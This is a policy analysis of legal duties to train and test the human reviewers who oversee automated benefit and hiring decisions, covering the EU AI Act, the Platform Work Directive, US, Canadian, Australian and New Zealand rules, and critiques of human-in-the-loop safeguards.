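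| Australia's disclosure rules | Nobody | – | 10 December 2026 | The privacy regulator |

The UK regulator's draft guidance also expects reviewers to have suitable training, but as part of its test for whether a decision is automated.

### Why benefits and employment are high-risk

The AI Act places its main oversight duties on high-risk systems, and an annex lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. The European Commission explains that benefits are listed because a decision to grant, refuse, cut or reclaim them can significantly affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights. Recruitment and staff management are listed because AI may repeat historical patterns of discrimination, according to the Commission's *Employment*.

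A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow preparatory task, but the Commission says a job-matching tool doesn't qualify for this exemption if its recommendations affect which candidates reach employers. The hiring manager's 35 percent score would therefore come from a high-risk system.

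However, the Act may not cover some of the software that has done the most harm. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A recital excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula or the Polish profiling program, so it would not have required their operators to train anyone. It might cover more elaborate rule-based software, because its new list of AI technologies includes expert systems.

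### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 tells developers what their product must make possible. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
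- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For the hiring manager, the first item means learning that the software transcribes some accents badly, and the third means knowing that a score based on a garbled transcript is weak evidence. The fourth requires a way to invite an applicant whom the software scored low. The developer has to supply the necessary information and controls, but Article 14 does not require it to train the manager.

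Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system, keep the logs it generates for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

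Article 26 lets deployers organise the oversight themselves, so it sets no syllabus, exam or minimum number of hours. An agency could run a two-day course with practice in spotting wrong outputs, or it could show a video. To challenge the video, a national authority would have to argue that it didn't provide the "necessary" training.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls mainly on developers, who have little control over the conditions in which people use their products. A developer can put a warning about over-reliance on the screen, but can't stop an agency from allowing reviewers only two minutes per case. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the warning appears, but would struggle to prove that a reviewer wasn't aware of her own bias.

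Deployers sometimes make the opposite mistake and leave oversight to the developer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. The practitioner says a deployer will have to show how it uses, monitors and logs each system, and how staff escalate problems. This is one adviser's experience, but it is consistent with the interviews in Ireland and the UK in which professionals described putting blind faith in other companies' compliance.

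### What changed on 27 July 2026

Article 4 covers AI in general, including low-risk tools such as a chatbot that drafts letters. From February 2025, it required organisations to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and contractors, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations must still consider what their staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

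This change is smaller than it appears because the old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts. An employer did not automatically break the law if one recruiter learned nothing from a course. The new wording mainly makes it harder for an authority to argue that staff overall knew too little, and an organisation that does nothing still breaks the law.

The amending law delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, which include benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

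The high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but systems for private employers have no final deadline.

Suppose a company starts selling a CV-ranking tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design. An employer who already uses it in 2027 need not assign a trained overseer under Article 26. The same seems to be true of an employer who first buys it in 2029, because the amending law extends the exemption to further copies of the same model. A benefits agency that introduced similar software in 2026 has until August 2030 to comply. Developers often update recruitment software, so whether a tool stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

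Penalties also differ between the two duties. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a blog by a company that sells software for tracking staff skills, notes that the Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 4. But the amended Act still requires member states to set penalties for any infringement, which may include warnings instead of fines. An employer's penalty for ignoring Article 4 may therefore depend on the country.

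### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override them. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

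The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising overseers for doing this work. The AI Act provides for "support" for overseers but has no such protection. The directive's protection could matter a great deal to a reviewer who keeps unblocking drivers whom the fraud software has flagged, though she may find it hard to prove that her overrides caused a bad appraisal.

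A driver whose account the platform has blocked is entitled to written reasons, can discuss the decision with a competent person at the company, and can ask for a review. The platform must reply to that request within two weeks. A company in Uber's position in the Amsterdam case would now have clearer duties, but only where the directive has become national law.

Most EU states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a survey by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three of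 the four countries in late November, all but Lithuania, and found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

Some of the delays may be short. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that Czechia expected the main provisions of its law to take effect on 1 January 2027. If a government remains late, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a law to protect whistleblowers. Until a country implements the directive, its platform workers generally can't rely on it against a private company, although Article 22 of the GDPR still protects them from some solely automated decisions.

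The delay affects a lot of people. The EU has about 43 million platform workers, and Human Rights Watch points out that the directive covers cleaners, carers and translators as well as drivers and couriers. The AI Act lets countries keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than EU law does, so a government could require tests of reviewers' skills in every workplace. That clause doesn't cover people who claim benefits.

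### The United States, Canada and Australia

M-25-21 is a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it presumes that systems that decide on federal benefits or federal employment are high-impact. People who operate such a system need enough training and assessment to interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the system and repeated periodically, but each agency decides how often.

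Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and should stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work, but the agency must report the waiver.

The agency does the work, judges whether it has done enough and grants the exceptions. Its statement that staff received "sufficient" training is weak evidence of compliance unless the agency also publishes what the training covered and how staff performed. Independent auditors could check this, but the Government Accountability Office's 2026 review of AI purchases found that agencies often failed to record what they had learned.

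The memorandum also doesn't apply to state governments or private employers. It would not have covered Michigan's unemployment agency or Arkansas' home-care programme, and it doesn't cover most of the offices where Americans apply for unemployment benefit or Medicaid.

Canada bases its training requirements on how much harm a federal system could do. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that determines its system's impact level. The levels range from I (little or no impact, brief and easily reversed) to IV (very serious and irreversible impact).

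| Level | Training | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | Documentation on how the system works | The system may decide alone |
| III | The same documentation, and a completed course | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | The same documentation, recurring courses, and a way to verify that staff completed them | A person makes the final decision |

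This sensibly concentrates effort where mistakes do the most harm. A system that automates a small one-off payment might be rated level II, and the department would only have to give its staff a manual. A system that helps decide whose disability pension to end would probably be rated at least level III, which requires a course and a human decision-maker. Departments therefore have some reason to underestimate their systems' impact, but they must publish the assessment, so outsiders can challenge it.

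Even at level IV, the department only has to verify that people completed the training. A caseworker who just clicked through the slides would meet this requirement, even if she could not spot wrongful refusals afterwards.

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. A claimant could learn from such a policy that software helps to assess her benefit, but not whether it made a mistake in her case. The rules don't require the agency to have a person review her case, or to train anyone who does.

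Disclosure is still useful, since people can't challenge a system they have never heard of. But people who received Robodebt letters knew that the department was claiming money from them, and many still couldn't work out that it had averaged their income. A general statement in a privacy policy would have helped them very little.

### Proof of training and proof of skill

Regulators usually check compliance by reading documents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks on oversight under the AI Act, from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well the oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button.

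So far, official guidance has been closer to the checklist. In May 2025 the European Commission published answers to common questions about Article 4. According to The National Law Review, the Commission advised organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI and to consider what they need to know about the risks of the systems they use. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that organisations don't need a certificate and can keep "an internal record of trainings".

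Such a record is easy to keep and somewhat useful. An inspector can use it to see whether an agency trained nobody, or trained its managers but not its caseworkers. If the record includes the course material, the inspector can also check whether the course covered the agency's own software or only AI in general.

But it provides very little evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. All the students in the spacecraft simulator experiment would have passed a checklist covering training and awareness, yet most of those who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

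Two agencies could therefore keep identical training registers even if reviewers in one catch 20 percent of the errors and those in the other catch 60 percent. The logs required by Article 26 wouldn't necessarily reveal this difference either, since they may record overrides without showing which ones were right.

Article 26 does offer an argument for asking for more, because it lists competence and training separately. An attendance record alone shouldn't be enough to prove both. A national authority could reasonably ask a benefits agency how it knows that its reviewers are competent, and a seeded error test would be a good way to show it. No court has yet decided whether the article requires such evidence.

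### Should the duty be flexible or measurable?

The EU's lawmakers loosened Article 4 because they thought strict obligations wouldn't suit every organisation and would especially burden small companies. This reasoning is convincing for a duty that covers almost every use of AI. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job adverts doesn't need the same training as an agency that uses a model to stop benefits. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic. AI Campus is a learning platform, so it has an interest in keeping some training duty but no obvious interest in weakening it.

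There is also too little evidence to justify a compulsory syllabus. Researchers haven't established which courses make caseworkers or recruiters better at catching errors, and a law that prescribed a course would be slow to change if the course didn't work. Flexible duties at least let agencies try different methods.

However, this is an argument against prescribing how to train people, not against measuring the results. If nobody knows which courses work, there is more reason to test the reviewers afterwards. Otherwise, each agency can try its own method for ten years without anyone finding out which was best. The people affected also can't choose who reviews their case, so they can't avoid an agency whose reviewers miss most errors.

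Lawmakers can write a requirement that an inspector can count. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent, trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. No comparable rule exists for benefits or hiring. A two-person rule there would measure effort rather than skill, and both people could miss the same error, but an inspector could at least tell whether the second check had happened.

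A legal pass mark for catching errors would be harder to get right. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch 60 percent of seeded errors, and the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A team that catches 60 percent but wrongly overrides 4 percent of correct outputs would pass, although its review raises the error rate to 5.8 percent. A team that catches 40 percent and wrongly overrides 1 percent would fail, although its review lowers the error rate to just under 4 percent. The law would have to account for both the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides, as well as how often the software is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Managers might also coach reviewers to recognise the test cases.

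Testing reviewers takes up a larger share of review time in a smaller organization. At 20 minutes per case, a test with 50 wrong and 150 correct outputs takes about 67 hours, or 4 percent of the time the hypothetical benefits agency spends on its 5,000 yearly reviews. An employer that spends four minutes on each of 300 applications a year needs 20 hours to review them, and a test with 200 applications would add more than 13. If reviewers caught 40 percent of the wrong outputs in that test, the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points. A hiring test could also include only errors that someone can prove.

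A sensible compromise would let organisations choose their own training but require the larger ones to test their reviewers when a wrong decision could do serious harm. These organisations would publish the share of errors their reviewers caught and the share of correct outputs they overrode, but would not have to reach a fixed pass mark. Small employers could rely on tests that a developer or trade association runs across many customers. Canada's impact levels already provide a way to decide which systems need these tests, and the Canadian government could add them to its requirements for levels III and IV.

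The EU could do something similar without changing the law again. Its amending law added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines won't bind the courts, but they could recommend that benefits agencies test their reviewers and keep the results with the attendance records.

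## When is a human reviewer the wrong safeguard?

Testing reviewers makes sense only if an agency should be relying on them. Reviewers can't correct a system's rules or purpose when reviewing a single case, and they add little without independent information to check the output against. Some critics also argue that requiring a reviewer does harm because it makes a bad system easier to approve.

### Green's argument

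The best-known case against relying on reviewers is Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress the discretion of the person who decides, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

He first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Agencies can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer in name only. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision anyway, so the restriction changes nothing.

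Discretion doesn't help if reviewers use it badly. US judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and many treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted facial recognition too much, judging matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green doesn't think "meaningful" input solves this. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand a system can make people trust wrong outputs more. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

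Green also argues that if reviewers don't stop errors, requiring them reassures the public without protecting anyone and lets agencies adopt systems they couldn't otherwise have justified. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. Similarly, an agency that expects staff to override its software often because it doesn't trust the software should improve it or stop using it.

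Green argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system that violates people's rights, and that their success would make the system harder to oppose. Better reviewers therefore wouldn't fully address his objections.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Green himself mentions that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County rejected many mistaken labels. He also says that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That may be true of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, but it isn't true of checking whether software has counted a payslip twice. His conclusion still holds if reviewers sometimes remove errors and sometimes add them, because an agency then can't assume that its own reviewers will help.

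### Justifying the system first

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, would require an agency to pass two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, it writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, are unacceptable however accurate the software or careful the reviewer. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm does in rigorous, transparent tests:

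| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test the two together. It would start with quick experiments on members of the public, then test its own practitioners, and monitor overrides after launch. It shouldn't use the algorithm unless these tests suggest that people will decide better with it and can oversee it.

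In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. One of Green's models is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

Amsterdam did much of the first stage when it tested Smart Check, and stopped the project after the pilot. Arkansas would have failed this stage because it hadn't projected the cuts to home care. But two rounds of experiments for every tool would be too much for a small county office, so agencies would have to share results. Elected bodies can also approve harmful systems, especially if officials mislead them, as happened with Robodebt.

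### Misplaced blame and "humanwashing"

A reviewer can also shield the organisation from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person operating an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This person protects the system instead, by being held responsible for something they barely controlled.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room did not directly display a crucial water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Early news coverage nevertheless blamed human error.

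In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. Elish argues that the people who designed the system and gave the driver the job of watching it also had some control over what happened.

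The hypothetical caseworker with a risk score and two minutes per case is in a similar position. If a family loses its hardship payment, her name is on the refusal, even though someone else chose the screen and the target.

Elish's examples are famous accidents used to explain an idea, so they don't show how often this happens. In the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals, some of the blame eventually reached ministers or senior officials.

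Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as using such language to make a system look as good as possible without admitting its possible downsides. They argue that the phrase confuses two kinds of loop. In a control loop, a machine senses something, acts on it and senses the result, and a person can step in. Someone whose friend keeps them "in the loop" hears the news but usually doesn't have to do anything. Readers may imagine a reviewer who can step in when the reviewer's position is closer to that of someone being kept informed.

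The paper suggests asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. These questions are useful for an agency that promises "a human makes the final decision", since it should be able to say how many errors its reviewers catch. But the paper has no new data, and it goes too far in saying that a person with no evident effect is probably a sign of humanwashing, because the agency may never have measured the effect.

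### What reviewers can still offer

The best reply to the critics is that reviewers sometimes know facts the software lacks. Allegheny County's workers could hear the call and open the correct records, and they apparently found families who needed help but had low scores. This argument supports human review only when reviewers have such facts or the time to ask for them.

People also value being heard. Green cites research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That is evidence about how people feel, not about whether human decisions are more accurate. One can reasonably think, as a matter of principle, that the state owes somebody a conversation before it stops her only income, even if the conversation rarely changes the result. But human review doesn't provide that conversation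 if the caseworker refuses the claim without contacting her.

The argument that a named decision-maker makes appeal possible is also mostly one of principle. A claimant should be able to find out who is responsible and demand reasons, but an appeal mainly requires the reasons, the evidence and someone with the power to change the decision. Idaho had people to hear appeals against its home-care formula, but they reportedly thought they couldn't question its results. If Elish is right, the decision letter may also name the wrong person. An agency could instead name the manager responsible for the system and have someone else hear the appeal.

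### New Zealand automates more decisions

New Zealand decided in 2026 that many benefit decisions don't need a reviewer. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill allows the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which pays benefits, to approve automated systems to "make any decision" under specified parts of benefits law, with "appropriate safeguards". Parliament passed the bill on 29 May, and the Governor-General signed it into law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The first changes took effect on 1 July, and the rules on children who turn 18 took effect on 4 September. The bill set 30 November as the start date for new rules on medical evidence.

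New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development said the changes don't involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) describes the software's first use, in yearly reviews of two benefits for people who care for someone else's child. The software continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer doesn't respond by the deadline.

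MSD explains in the bill's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), that it expects automation to reduce the burden on frontline staff and improve efficiency and accuracy. Together with a 2025 law on yearly reviews, the changes are supposed to save NZ$158 million over five years. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said automation frees staff to help people with more complex needs, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*.

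The opposition Green Party objected to the automation itself. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026) called it "a deliberate choice" to make help harder to get. The Green Party (2026) argued that a computer can't judge what a family needs this week or whether the rules fit the family's situation. The party wants more frontline staff instead.

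Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* criticizes Parliament for passing the bill under urgency, without committee hearings or public submissions. MSD acknowledges that it did no targeted consultation with Māori, who are overrepresented among people on benefits. It also reports that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a broad power. An elected body approved the bill, as Green would want, but the public had almost no chance to examine it first.

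MSD's standard for automated decisions includes a safeguard that Green warns against. If MSD can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, it must add "substantial human involvement", and the decision then no longer counts as automated. But in the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people largely reproduced the bias in the recommendations they saw. Unless MSD shows that its staff would correct the bias, it would be safer not to use the process.

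In September, MSD published a review of more than 30,000 payments that it had wrongly suspended under the 2025 law. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, 16,720 of them were winter energy payments to pensioners and veterans, which officials had forgotten to exempt when they drafted the law. Most of the others were suspended because staff couldn't process people's paperwork in time.

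A reviewer who checked cases one at a time would also have had to apply the drafting mistake. She could have prevented the other suspensions by checking whether the person's form was waiting in the backlog, but only if the backlog hadn't taken up all her time. An automatic rule against suspending anyone whose form had arrived would also have prevented them, if someone recorded each form when it arrived.

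### Comparing the alternatives

| Alternative | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes only favourable decisions | Most cases are simple | Refusals still need good reviewers |
| No AI for some decisions | The purpose is unacceptable, or the decision needs personal judgement | People can be biased and inconsistent too |
| Review only on appeal | Mistakes are minor, obvious and easy to reverse | Many people never appeal |
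| Independent audit | Errors form a pattern across cases | It often comes after the harm |
| Oversight by unions or claimants | The dispute is about rules, staffing or purpose | Agencies can often ignore it |

Automating only favourable decisions would keep much of what New Zealand hopes to gain. Suppose an agency reviews 100,000 benefits a year, and 80,000 people confirm that nothing has changed, 12,000 report a change and 8,000 don't reply. Software could continue the 80,000 unchanged benefits, and staff could phone the 8,000 people who didn't reply before suspending anyone. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 1,333 hours, or about a year's work for one person. If one in ten of those people had posted a form or been in hospital, the calls would let 800 people keep their income.

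But it isn't always obvious which decisions are favourable. If software continues a benefit at the current rate, a claimant who is now entitled to more loses out. If the software pays someone too much, the agency may later demand the money back.

Refusing to use AI is the only option in the table that fully answers an objection to the system's purpose. Human decisions can still be unfair, as Amsterdam found when it measured its caseworkers' bias. Green adds that an agency that rejects an algorithm can also improve how its staff decide.

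Review on appeal costs less than reviewing every case, but Green objects that people must seek help after they have been harmed, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Suppose the 500 errors that the agency's software makes in 10,000 decisions are all wrongful refusals. If a tenth of those people appeal and four fifths of those appeals succeed, appeals correct 40 errors and leave 460. The reviewers described earlier left 490 wrong decisions, because they corrected 200 errors but added 190. Relying on appeals produces fewer wrong decisions overall, but it leaves 460 people wrongly refused instead of 300, so it's a poor choice when someone could lose their home after a refusal. The agency could reduce the harm by continuing to pay existing claimants until it decides their appeals.

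Auditors can find patterns that no reviewer sees in a single file, such as the Dutch childcare model's use of a nationality indicator. They need access to complete records. When the second New Zealand problem emerged, MSD couldn't say how many people were affected because the information was in individual files. Auditors also need to question the rule itself, which Australia's Ombudsman didn't do with income averaging. The evidence for audits comes mostly from individual cases like these, so it doesn't show how often audits prevent harm.

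Unions and claimants' groups can challenge decisions that individual reviewers have to accept. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warned that MSD lacks the staff to monitor its growing use of automation. The union represents people whose jobs are at risk, so it isn't a neutral judge of how many staff MSD needs. Frontline staff did spot the winter energy problem, though. One raised it on 30 April and others kept raising it, but senior managers didn't hear of it until 13 August. A union that could demand an investigation after the first few reports might have shortened that delay.

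Such groups need some power over the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop Smart Check, and the city piloted it anyway. Under Green's proposal, the city council would have had to consider that objection before launch and could have refused permission.
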